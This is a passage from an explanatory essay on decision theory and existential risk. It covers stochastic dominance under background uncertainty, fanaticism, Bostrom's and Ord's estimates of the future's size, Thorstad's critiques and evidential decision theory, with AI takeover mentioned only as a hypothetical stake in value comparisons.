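Tarsney applies these results to a choice between saving one life for certain and a project that might prevent an existential catastrophe. He sets the prize at 10^52 lives, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many an interstellar civilization could support, and assumes that the background spread is at least 10^9 lives. He measures spread by the shortest interval that holds half the probability, which is about 1.4ρ for a Laplace distribution, but the difference doesn't matter here. On these assumptions, the project dominates saving the one life if its probability of success is above roughly 10^−9.

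The project has the higher expected value at any probability above 10^−52. The dominance threshold is about 10^43 times higher, at about 10^−9, and between the two a person may still save the one life instead. But many real projects may be above the dominance threshold. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is a thousand times above it, so she has to choose the project over saving one life, however cautious she is.

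A choice can be far from small, with a stake 10^43 times the spread, and dominance can still settle it in favour of the long shot. The ratio V/ρ shows how far dominance and expected value can differ, but they differ on a particular project only if its probability falls between c/V and c/ρ.

The philanthropist could save 1,000 lives for certain, while her extinction project has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. If ρ is a billion lives, her threshold is also exactly one in a million. If ρ is a trillion, the threshold is one in a billion and the extinction project dominates easily. Tarsney thinks a spread of a billion is probably much too low.

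### When humanity may survive anyway

The long-shot formula assumes that nothing happens if the project fails, but humanity may survive anyway. Let s be the chance of survival without her project, and suppose the project raises it to s + p. The health programme adds c whether or not humanity survives. We can use the same Laplace background to work out when the project dominates, assuming V is many times ρ and c is small.

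For a total far below the central guess for the background, the world falls short only if humanity dies out and the background is also very bad. The project reduces the chance of this by the fraction p/(1 − s), the share of the extinction risk it removes. The health programme reduces that chance by a fraction of about c/ρ.

The world can reach an extremely high total only if humanity survives and the background is also very good. The project raises the chance of such a total by the fraction p/s, and the programme again changes it by about c/ρ.

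The totals in between are easier for the project, so it dominates when

p ≥ (c/ρ) × s or (c/ρ) × (1 − s), whichever is larger.

This is at least half the long-shot threshold and at most equal to it. If survival is 80% likely, ρ is a billion lives and the health programme saves 1,000, the threshold is 0.8 in a million. The philanthropist's one-in-a-million project is just above it.

When survival is more likely than not, the last people to accept the project are those who care most about reaching extremely good totals. People who mainly fear bad totals accept it sooner, because a small cut in the probability of extinction removes a larger share of the risk when that risk is small.

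### A smaller future for certain

All of this depends on the certain good being small. Suppose a government can impose permanent limits on AI that would guarantee humanity a long but modest future, worth 0.4V. It can instead take a course with an even chance of a future worth V and an even chance of an AI takeover that leaves nothing of value. The second course has an expected value of 0.5V, which is 25% higher than the first.

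With c = 0.4V and p = 0.5, the long-shot formula implies that the gamble dominates as long as V is no more than about 0.82ρ. When V is larger, dominance allows the government to choose the modest future. Expected value favours the gamble whenever the chance of the full future is above 40%, whatever the size of V. For the gamble to dominate, that chance must be at least 52% when V equals ρ, 74% when V is 3ρ and 98% when V is 10ρ.

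At V = 10ρ, the government's choice looks like this:

| Total, measured from the central guess for the background | Chance of reaching it with the gamble | Chance of reaching it with the modest future |
|---|---|---|
| 2ρ higher | 53% | 93% |
| 6ρ higher | 50% | 7% |

When the stake is larger than the spread, which option is better depends on which totals a person cares about, and uncertainty about the rest of the universe is too small to hide the difference between the options.

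A person with a *bounded* utility function, which levels off as value increases, may well choose the modest future. If most of the rise in her utility comes before the total is 2ρ above the central guess, that future gives her nearly everything she wants, while the gamble gives her only about a 50% chance of it. If most of the rise instead comes around 6ρ, the gamble is better. Both utility functions are bounded, and both are compatible with dominance.

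Buchak's risk-weighted theory can also favour the smaller future. Suppose a person weights each possible improvement by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. If she ignored the background, the even chance of V would be worth only 0.25V to her, so she would always prefer the certain 0.4V. With the Laplace background included, she prefers the gamble until V reaches about 1.88ρ, then switches to the smaller future. Dominance requires her to gamble only up to 0.82ρ. Between the two figures, she should still gamble according to Buchak's theory, though dominance would allow her to refuse.

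As V grows, dominance comes to permit very cautious choices. However large the prize, an even chance of it doesn't dominate a certain good larger than 0.69ρ. Dominance even permits preferring a certain future worth 7ρ to a 99.9% chance of one worth a million times ρ. Many people will think this much caution is irrational. They may be right, but they need a stronger principle than dominance to show it, and the standard axioms of expected utility theory don't supply one.

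Dominance has very different implications for two kinds of existential choice. The first is between changing the probability of a vast future and securing an ordinary good, such as saving 1,000 lives. Here dominance may require taking the long shot, even at a very low probability. The second is between two vast futures. Decisions about how much risk to accept in developing AI may be of this second kind, if caution would mean losing a large part of what the future could contain.

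### What remains optional

*Fanaticism*, in decision theory, is the view that a large enough prize can outweigh a certain good, however tiny the probability of getting the prize. Critics often accuse *longtermists*, who hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, of relying on fanaticism. Tarsney suggests that if longtermists can raise the probability of an astronomically good future by significantly more than one in a billion, then anyone who cares about total value has to prefer doing so to saving one life, provided doing so also has higher expected value. Longtermists would then need to defend only the rule against choosing dominated options, not fanaticism.

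Tarsney thinks the reply fails when the probability is around 10^−30. A 10^−30 chance of 10^52 lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but at that probability it becomes plausible that a person is permitted to save the one life instead. In the 2020 version of his paper, he presents this freedom as an advantage of reasoning from dominance, because it fits the intuition that extreme long shots are optional. In his 2026 book, he argues that rationality rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

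Some people will find it just as absurd to be required to take a bet at odds of one in a billion. Tarsney replies that the arguments for dominance are much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such bets, so we should treat the result as a discovery. That seems right about dominance itself. But the result also depends on additivity, independence and a wide enough background, and someone who is very confident that she is permitted to refuse the bet could reasonably doubt one of those instead.

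Theories that limit the influence of small probabilities don't always make reducing extinction risk optional, either. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, if the universe is very likely to be very good, a person with a bounded utility function will prefer reducing the probability of extinction to improving every outcome.

For example, suppose extinction has a utility of 0, survival has a utility of 0.999, and the upper limit is 1. Any improvement to the surviving world can add at most 0.001 to her expected utility. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points adds almost 0.002. The flattening that made her unwilling to gamble for a vast prize also makes her unwilling to give up much to improve an already excellent future, but losing that future would still be a disaster.

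The post reports that Tarsney considers a fix in which utility reaches its highest and lowest values instead of only approaching them. But then either some outcome is the best possible, or the person must be indifferent to improvements beyond a certain point. He finds both very implausible.

Risk-weighted views can also make extinction risk more important. With the squared weighting, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% raises the weight on the long future from 0.64 to 0.6561. This increase is 1.6 times the change in probability, so this cautious person would give up more than an expected-value maximizer to reduce the risk. If survival were only 20% likely, the same one-point increase would raise the weight by 0.0041, and she would give up much less. Risk aversion therefore favours preventing extinction over ordinary goods only when survival is already likely.

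### The same ceiling in average utilitarianism

Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, violates additivity, so the dominance argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it also limits how important a large future can be, and that limit again depends on what exists elsewhere.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a choice between improving the lives of the present generation and avoiding an existential catastrophe. Let C be the size of the present generation, F the size of the future population that will exist only if we avoid the catastrophe, and Z the size of the background population, which exists either way. We can rearrange one of their equations to find the largest gain in the present generation's total welfare that an average utilitarian should forgo to avoid the catastrophe:

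F × (average welfare in F − average welfare in Z and C together) × (Z + C)/(Z + C + F).

Without the last factor, the answer would grow in proportion to F, much as it does for someone who adds up welfare. The last factor prevents this because F × (Z + C)/(Z + C + F) can never be larger than Z + C. However many people the future contains, it counts for no more than a population of size Z + C. Once future people vastly outnumber everyone else, the world's average is already close to theirs, so adding more of them barely changes it.

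This closely resembles the long shot, where a prize of V counts for at most ρ. Here, a future of F people counts for at most Z + C. But the average utilitarian's ceiling depends on the background population being large, whether or not she knows its exact size, while the dominance argument depends on people being unsure how much background value there is. In the dominance argument, a vast background of known value would not limit how much the prize counts.

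In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the present generation has 10^10 people and the future population has 10^17, or roughly ten billion people per century for a billion years. Average welfare is 2 in the future population and 0 in the background. In the present generation it is 1 if we give priority to avoiding catastrophe and 1.5 if we don't, unless they are solving for one of these figures. They measure the importance of avoiding catastrophe by the gain in present welfare worth forgoing, by the value of the future population as a multiple of the value of raising the present average from 1 to 1.5, and by the loss worth imposing on the present generation.

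| Background population (Z) | Gain worth forgoing | Value of the future ÷ value of the present gain | Loss worth imposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 10^10 | about 2 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^13 | about 4,000 | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^7 | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| No limit | 2 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^17 |

The 10^13 figure is a deliberately low estimate of the number of past mammals, reduced to account for their shorter lives and smaller brains. A background population of 10^20 could consist of a thousand civilizations as populous as ours might become. In the bottom row, average utilitarianism agrees with a view that adds up how far each person's welfare is above the background average.

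The second and third columns show the ceiling. With no background, a future of 10^17 people is worth only about twice as much as a modest improvement for the ten billion people alive now. With a background of 10^13, it is worth 4,000 times as much. Only a background much larger than the future population removes the ceiling.

The last column has no upper limit because, in that case, the present generation bears its loss in the world where the future population exists. The present generation is then such a small part of the total population that even a terrible loss hardly lowers the average.

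Since real choices change only the probability of catastrophe, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) use a different measure in the published version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They ask how much average welfare the present generation should give up per unit of reduction in that probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and present average welfare is 1, the answer is about 2 with no background population, 4,000 with a background population of 10^13, and 20 million with one of 10^20. Cutting the risk by one in a billion is then worth 0.0004% of the present generation's welfare if the background population is 10^13, and 2% if it is 10^20.

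These results assume that future people would be better off than the average in the rest of the universe. If they would be worse off, the same reasoning implies that their existence would be bad when the background population is large.

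## How much is at stake in an existential choice

Tarsney values preventing extinction at 10^52 lives by comparing a future full of people with an empty one. The stake V in a real choice is the difference in value between futures, so it depends on what would happen without humanity as well as what humanity could achieve.

### What would come instead

Let H be the value of humanity's future if it goes well. If humanity dies out and nothing takes its place, the stake in preventing extinction is H. But something might take its place. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, considers it conceivable that another intelligent species could evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may remain habitable. He thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. The new species might also lack the qualities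 we have reason to value.

Other civilizations might use the space too. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have colonized much of it before we arrive. If others would fill 90% of the space humanity could use, and would use it equally well, human extinction would reduce total value by only 0.1H.

Aliens who would live in a galaxy only if humans never settled it are not part of what Tarsney and Thomas call the background population, because human survival would prevent them from existing.

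After an AI takeover, AI systems might spread through the same galaxies that humans would have settled. Their civilization might be full of conscious beings whose lives go well, contain no conscious beings at all, or contain suffering on an enormous scale.

| What happens if humanity loses its future | Value of the replacement | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 0 | H |
| Other civilizations use 90% of the space equally well | 0.9H | 0.1H |
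| AI systems create an equally good future | H | 0 |
| AI systems create a future without conscious beings | 0 | H |
| AI systems create a future as bad as ours would have been good | −H | 2H |

The fourth row assumes that a civilization without conscious beings has no value.

Nobody knows which row describes our situation. Because V covers every outcome a choice could bring about, any chance of a terrible AI future raises it to 2H. The chance of a good replacement reduces the expected loss, but it doesn't reduce V as long as an empty future is also possible. This matters most to someone whose work on AI might backfire, because even a tiny chance of a huge loss can stop an option from dominating.

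A choice can also have a vast stake without threatening anyone's survival. Bostrom counts a future as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches the height of its technological power but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so he does not treat the replacement of *Homo sapiens* as automatically bad. If one set of permanent institutions would lead to a future worth H and another to a future worth 0.99H, the choice between them has a stake of 0.01H. If H is 10^52 lives, that stake is 10^50 lives, far more than the whole future of a civilization that never left Earth.

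### From stars to lives

Bostrom's most modest estimate covers only Earth. If Earth supported a population of a billion for another billion years, there would be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a century each.

For the larger estimates, he starts with the furthest reachable distance, which he takes to be 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years. At the density he uses, a sphere of that radius holds about 6 × 10^51 kg of ordinary matter, which is 3 × 10^21 times the mass of the sun. He divides this by 100 to allow for matter that doesn't shine as stars, leaving about 3 × 10^19 stars like ours.

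For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that one star in 1,000 has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, an average of a million people per star. For simulated people, he uses an estimate that advanced computers powered by a star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, each star could power 10^25 simulated minds at once. He assumes that stars last five billion years on average.

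| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 |
| People alive at once, per star | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| Duration in years | 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Total years of life | 3 × 10^34 | 1.5 × 10^54 |
| Lives of a century each | 3 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^52 |

Bostrom rounds these totals down to 10^32 and 10^52 lives. He also gives the simulated total as 10^71 computer operations, but it should be about 5 × 10^78 because he left out the number of seconds in a year. This error doesn't affect the number of lives.

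These numbers are estimates of what might be possible, and Bostrom says the last few inputs to the biological estimate are debatable. In 2003 he assumed ten billion people per star, 10,000 times as many as in the later calculation. If computer simulations of people would not be conscious, or their lives would not be worth living, the estimate falls by an even larger factor, from 10^52 to 10^32.

### How far anyone could go

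The expansion of the universe sets an upper limit on all such estimates. Space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so nothing sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this distance is 16.5 billion light years. The sphere within it, called the affectable region, makes up about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years.

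Ord estimates that the affectable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least 30 times as many stars as Bostrom's inputs imply. With Ord's star counts, Bostrom's method gives 10^34 to 10^36 biological lives, or about 5 × 10^53 to 5 × 10^55 simulated ones. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom raised his estimates in 2014 to at least 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 simulated ones.

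Practical limits could lower these estimates. If spacecraft could average only a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a tenth of the distance and so only a thousandth of the matter. Bostrom's calculation also does not account for travel time. According to Ord, reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light, by which time many of today's stars will have burned out. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and dropping matter into black holes could release far more energy than stars ever do.

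Rival civilizations could also take some of the space. Ord calculates that a civilization setting out now would have to start within 33 billion light years of Earth to reach any place we could also reach. Civilizations that set out earlier could come from further away.

All these limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as it does in the standard cosmological model. If it does, V is finite. If humanity would otherwise have the affectable region to itself, V could plausibly be anywhere from 10^29 lives, for slow-moving biological settlers, to 10^58.

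### Whether a long future is likely

A civilization that could fill billions of galaxies might still die out within a few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written several critiques of the case for reducing existential risk, argues that many estimates of the value of doing so neglect this possibility.

In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20%, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries. She lowers the chance of extinction this century by f × r. If humanity gets through the century, the expected value from this century onwards is v/r. Multiplying the two gives

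f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, and eliminating it is worth one century's value. This holds whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the level of risk cancels out.

Growth in the value of each century makes reducing risk more valuable, but not by enough to restore the astronomical figures. If value grows with the square of the time elapsed, then at a constant 20% risk, a one-tenth cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value grows with the cube, as it might for a civilization spreading in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth about 60 times the value of the present century.

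*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies a related criticism to Bostrom's claim about Earth-bound humanity. Bostrom says that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because it adds a 10^−8 chance of getting 10^16 lives. But those lives exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long requires an average risk per century below about two in a million. Researchers often estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require a huge reduction in the risk during each century, including centuries that people alive today can do little about.

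Preventing one kind of catastrophe still leaves humanity exposed to the others. Thorstad shows how much this can matter by revising a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that, without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. They estimated the risk in three ways, one for each row of the table.

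| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With a total risk of 20% per century | If the spending also reduces risk only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

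The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so they are the better buy under the last column's assumptions. Thorstad also objects to treating the number of people a place could support as the number who will live there. He points out that, on the usual models of population change, the human population could easily fall far below a billion. Any estimate of the number of simulated people depends on how many minds a future society would choose to run, as well as how many its computers could support.

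Strictly, none of this reduces V, because even a constant 20% risk leaves a minute chance that humanity lasts a million centuries. But the calculations do reveal a case in which V makes a choice look larger than it is. When the chance of surviving to each later century falls at a steady rate, we can put the whole distribution of possible futures into the exponential test for dominance. If m is the average value of the future that survival would bring, the long shot's expected gain has to be about

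1 + m/ρ

times the sure gain. The largest possible future no longer appears in the formula.

A vast possible gain makes a gamble large only if it contributes a substantial share of the expected value. Suppose each century contains ten billion lives and the background spread is a trillion lives. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, averting extinction this century adds five centuries on average, or 50 billion lives. The required multiple is then only about 1.05, so a project to prevent extinction is almost as small a gamble as ordinary charity.

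### A safe period, and how likely it has to be

The results are very different if the present danger is temporary. Many people who worry about extinction accept the *time of perils hypothesis*, which says that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next five centuries and one in a million in each century after that. Under the formula in *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8,000 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls.

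Space settlement could provide such safety because, as Ord points out, a civilization spread across many stars and galaxies would survive disasters that destroy some of its settlements. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will cut off each group of galaxies from the others, so a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Before then, wars and dangerous ideologies could spread between settlements. A civilization could also survive while its values drift so far that its original aims fail.

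In a 2025 exchange, Thorstad and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell debated how confident we must be in a future safe period to make the case for reducing extinction risk. Chappell argued that critics can't dismiss the hypothesis of a safe period by showing that it is probably false, because even a 1% chance of a vast future makes the expected stakes high unless an equally credible possibility cancels it out.

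Thorstad replied that we can't just assume a probability such as 1%. We can invent countless scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude each other. The time of perils hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that these strong claims together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15.

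Chappell said he was explaining how expected value works, not offering 1% as an estimate that everyone must accept. He considers lasting safety far more credible than endless carols. We have good reason to agree, since people generally want to avoid extinction and will work to make their civilization safer, whereas almost nobody wants the carols. But we can't infer from this how likely such efforts are to succeed for a billion years.

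The disagreement hardly matters for V, since any real possibility of a vast future makes V vast. Chappell is right that a small probability can be enough if we go by expected value. But dominance requires less of a cautious person than expected value does, because with a Laplace background, even the largest prize counts as no more than ρ under dominance.

Suppose she gives 99% of her credence to the model with a constant 20% risk, and 1% to a future of 10^32 lives. Survival is then worth about 10^30 lives in expectation, almost all of it from the 1%. But if her background spread is a trillion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction dominates saving only up to about 57,000 lives for certain. Without the 1%, that limit would be about 48,000. Her credence in a vast future therefore multiplies the expected value of survival by about 2 × 10^19 but raises the limit by only a fifth.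 With a background spread of 10^20 lives, the vast future would matter far more, and the same project would dominate saving up to about a trillion lives.

### Why a small push isn't a small gamble

A donor might accept that humanity's future is enormous but deny that her own gamble is large. Suppose her money raises the chance that humanity survives from 80% to 80.001%. She could say that humanity was very likely to survive anyway and that she has barely changed the odds.

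When someone raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, the amount at stake, V, is still the whole difference in value between a world with a human future and a world without one. Much less is at stake in a choice that makes the future slightly larger, such as setting out into space a year earlier. Ord calculates that a civilization loses about one part in five billion of the volume it could reach for each year it delays. If humanity's future would contain 10^32 lives, starting a year earlier might add 2 × 10^22 lives, provided that humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in five billion has a similar expected gain, but its stake is 10^32 lives rather than 2 × 10^22. If the background spread were 10^27 lives, starting earlier would be a very small gamble and raising the chance of survival would be a very large one.

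The donor might also argue that the background should include the uncertainty she already had about the value of humanity's future, which might be nothing or 10^32 lives. The background's spread would then be about as large as the stake, and her small push would change very little.

Background value has to be independent of the choice, but her donation works by changing the probability of that future, so counting that future as background would count it twice. We can see the problem by supposing that she is sure how much value the rest of the universe contains, and comparing her donation with a health programme that saves 1,000 lives. The totals in the table are relative to a world in which humanity dies out and the programme doesn't exist.

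| Total value | Chance of reaching it with the health programme | Chance of reaching it with the extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 100% | 80.001% |
| H | 80% | 80.001% |

Neither option dominates, even though H may be enormous and humanity's survival is very uncertain. The decision-maker's uncertainty is wide, but it has a gap between an empty future and a vast one. Uncertainty about how large the vast future would be doesn't close the gap at the lower end, because that uncertainty applies only if humanity survives.

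Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make the donor's donation to the extinction project dominate the health programme, although uncertainty about humanity's future can't. If the background is Laplace and much narrower than H, then by the formula for a project that raises an existing chance of survival, her donation dominates once the background spread reaches 80 million lives. She may therefore have to choose the extinction project, but the reason is that ρ is large compared with the 1,000 lives she gives up.

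Humanity's future can still be background for other decisions. When someone chooses between two health programmes that won't noticeably affect humanity's survival, her uncertainty about how many people will live in the next million years is independent of the choice. If that uncertainty is spread smoothly enough, it can help make her gamble small.

### When other people are likely to choose as you do

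So far, the stake has included only what a choice causes. In *evidential decision theory*, you judge each option by how good you would expect the world to be if you learned you had chosen it. This can differ from judging the option by its effects. For example, if a very similar person faces the same choice in a distant galaxy, your decision is evidence about hers, even though neither of you can influence the other.

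If someone accepts this theory, the stake in her choice about extinction may be far larger than one civilization's future. If n similar people on n worlds are likely to choose as she does, she is in effect choosing for all of them, and V can be up to n times as large. Some of what she would otherwise have counted as background becomes part of the payoff, because it is no longer independent of her choice. Under *causal decision theory*, which counts only what a choice causes, the stake doesn't change.

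Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that such a large increase in V gives a cautious person less freedom to depart from expected value. If the gambles on different worlds succeed or fail independently, good and bad luck average out. Suppose ten billion philanthropists each take a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction on their own world. Together they can expect to save about 10,000 civilizations, and the result will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. If they all fund health programmes instead, they save 1,000 lives each, or ten trillion in total. Saving a single civilization with 10^16 lives ahead of it would outweigh that.

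With a finite number of worlds, Wilkinson finds that some cautious people can still disagree with expected value. There may be too few worlds for the averaging to satisfy someone who is extremely risk-averse. A person with constant absolute risk aversion may never change her mind, however many there are. This has a direct consequence for dominance. With a Laplace background and independent results, the test for n copies of a gamble is

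(E[e^(−X/ρ)])^n ≤ 1,

which holds exactly when the test for one copy does. Here X is the gain from the gamble minus any sure gain given up for it. If the spread of the remaining background stays the same, extra worlds multiply the stake without changing whether the gamble dominates.

Wilkinson's main argument relies on infinitely many worlds, which several leading cosmological theories predict. He compares two infinite worlds by adding up the difference in value between them inside a growing sphere. The first world is better if, wherever the sphere is centred, its total value inside the sphere eventually exceeds the second's and stays higher. When infinitely many similar people choose the option with the higher expected value, the law of large numbers makes it certain that their choices produce the better world. Even an extremely cautious person who prefers better worlds to worse ones then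 has no reason to choose the other option.

Wilkinson argues that the result holds even if some agents' choices are only weakly correlated with the agent's own, and even if a minority of people tend to choose the opposite way. The agent also doesn't have to be sure that there are infinitely many worlds. She can avoid the result only if her utility has an upper limit or she ignores some substantial probabilities, both of which he considers extreme. Many philosophers find an upper limit on utility more plausible than he does, so this part of his argument is less secure than the rest.

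It is also uncertain how much a person can infer about others' choices from her own. In *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, people act on such correlations by compromising with distant agents who have different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea gives humans useful guidance. He suggests that agents' choices are much more strongly correlated with those of others who share their values. Even if DiGiovanni is right, Wilkinson's argument could still work, because it requires only that enough people face similar choices and are likely to make them in the same way.

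A more serious difficulty for choices about AI is that the results on different worlds may not be independent. Wilkinson allows some dependence, but only if the stakes are limited and success on one world is weaker and weaker evidence of success on worlds further away. That is reasonable for asteroid defences but much less so for a method of making advanced AI safe, because a method with a basic flaw may fail on every world that tries it, however far apart they are.

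In that case good and bad luck don't average out. A million worlds that rely on the same method are taking one gamble with a million times the stake. Suppose the alternative is again to save 1,000 lives for certain on each world, the background spread is a trillion lives, and each civilization's future would contain far more lives than that. For one world acting alone, the gamble would dominate with only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If all million worlds succeed or fail together, the chance has to be about one in a thousand. Evidential decision theory would then make the existential choice larger without making a cautious person risk-neutral about it.

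## How wide the background is beside that stake

Even a future of 10^52 lives could be a small part of the universe's total value. Humanity could reach only a small part of the universe, and the rest may contain other civilizations with long futures of their own. If there are many of them, and we don't know whether their members' lives are mostly good or mostly bad, our uncertainty about total value could be far greater than the value at stake in humanity's survival. A gamble on extinction would then be small in the same sense as the Basic Gamble.

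### The size of the universe

Nobody knows whether the universe is finite. If it is finite and has the simplest possible shape, space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball. The gentler the curvature, the larger the universe, so the failure to detect any curvature sets a minimum size. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*, concluded with 99% confidence that the radius of curvature is more than 42 billion parsecs and the universe contains more than 251 Hubble spheres, a cosmological unit of volume.

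Tarsney and Thomas (2024) infer from the figure of 251 Hubble spheres that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the part we can observe, and so about 154 times the size of the affectable region. The minimum may be higher. A closed universe has a volume of 2π² times the cube of its radius of curvature, so a radius of 42 billion parsecs (137 billion light years) makes it about 120 times the size of the observable universe and 2,700 times the size of the affectable region. The two estimates seem to differ because 7.7 is based on a Hubble sphere with a radius of about 14 billion light years, but a universe with a radius of curvature of 42 billion parsecs has the volume of 251 spheres only if each sphere has a radius of about 36 billion light years.

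Both answers rely partly on the possibility that the universe is infinite. Vardanyan and colleagues averaged their results over several models, and the data favour flat ones, in which space goes on forever. We set infinite universes aside in this section, so we should use a weaker limit. In *How flat can you get?* (2009), the same astronomers found that without such averaging they could be confident of only about five Hubble spheres. If those spheres also have a radius of 36 billion light years, the universe is still about 50 times the size of the affectable region, and about 98% of it is out of reach.

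The universe has no known maximum size. Tarsney and Thomas cite the physicist Brian Greene on models of *inflation*, in which the early universe expanded extremely fast. In many of these models, the universe is more than 10^30 times larger than the region we could affect, which makes that region a smaller share of the universe than a grain of sand is of the Earth.

So the claim that most of the universe is out of reach is secure. But a large universe doesn't support the argument if we know how much value it contains, because the theorems require our uncertainty about that value to have large tails.

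### Tarsney's case for large tails

Tarsney adapts the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilizations we might detect. To estimate the number of beings whose lives matter morally, he multiplies the number of galaxies by the number of stars per galaxy, populations per star, generations per population and individuals per generation. Multiplying the result by average welfare gives total welfare. The speed of light and the eventual exhaustion of all energy sources limit how large a population can grow and how long it can last, but nothing we know of limits the number of galaxies.

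He turns this into a probability distribution using the *astronomer's prior* from Vardanyan and colleagues. Given that the universe is finite, this prior treats all values of a curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The parameter is inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so the probability density of a radius a is proportional to a^(−3). Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the density of a given volume is proportional to volume^(−5/3). The chance that the universe is more than k times its minimum volume is then k^(−2/3), so a thousandfold increase in volume makes the chance only a hundred times smaller. Observations can't make this chance fall faster at very large volumes, because an almost flat universe looks the same as an even flatter one.

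Tarsney needs two more assumptions to get from the size of the universe to its value: that larger universes do not have far fewer inhabitants per galaxy, and that average welfare could be either positive or negative. Total value then has large tails in both directions.

However, this prior lengthens the tails more than it widens the middle. If we treat the minimum size as a sharp cut-off, half the probability lies within 2.8 times the minimum. If the minimum is 154 affectable regions, the median finite universe contains about 440, and only 1% of the probability lies above 154,000.

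Tarsney also argues that thin tails would require absurd confidence. If someone's uncertainty about the total followed a bell curve, then far enough from the centre they would consider one total vastly more probable than another that differed by a single life, and no evidence we have could justify that.

This is persuasive for single lives but much less so for whole civilizations, because evidence may be able to distinguish two hypotheses that differ by an entire civilization. If totals one life apart never differ in probability density by more than one part in a billion, that guarantees a spread ρ of about a billion lives. But over 10^32 lives, the same limit allows the density to change by a factor of e^(10^23).

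His remaining argument is that someone unsure which distribution is correct should average the candidates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Far enough from the centre, the heaviest-tailed candidate determines the tails of the average, so any real credence in a distribution with large tails gives her overall distribution large tails too.

But a small credence in a wide distribution doesn't make the background wide. Suppose someone gives 99% of her credence to a Laplace background with a spread of 0.1V and 1% to one with a spread of 100V. With the narrow background alone, a long shot needs ten times the expected gain of a small sure good before it dominates. Adding the wide background leaves that figure at almost exactly ten, because nearly all the density near the centre still comes from the narrow one. For existential choices to count as small gambles, most of a person's credence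 has to be on backgrounds that are wide compared with V.

### How the spread grows with the number of civilizations

Suppose there are N civilizations beyond our reach, and our uncertainty about the value of each one has a standard deviation of V. If their values are unrelated, good and bad surprises partly cancel out. The variances add up to N × V², so the standard deviation of the total is √N × V. If instead they all share an unknown average value, and our uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of V, any error about the average is multiplied by N, with no cancellation. The standard deviation of the total is then N × V.

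The table also shows how large a long shot's expected gain must be, as a multiple of a small sure gain, for the long shot to dominate the sure gain. The figures are for a Laplace background, where ρ is the standard deviation divided by 1.41.

| Other civilizations (N) | Standard deviation if values are unrelated | Multiple required | Standard deviation if the average is unknown | Multiple required |
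|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10V | 1.07 | 100V | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 100V | 1.007 | 10,000V | 1.00007 |
| 10^9 | 32,000V | 1.00002 | 10^9 × V | 1.0000000007 |

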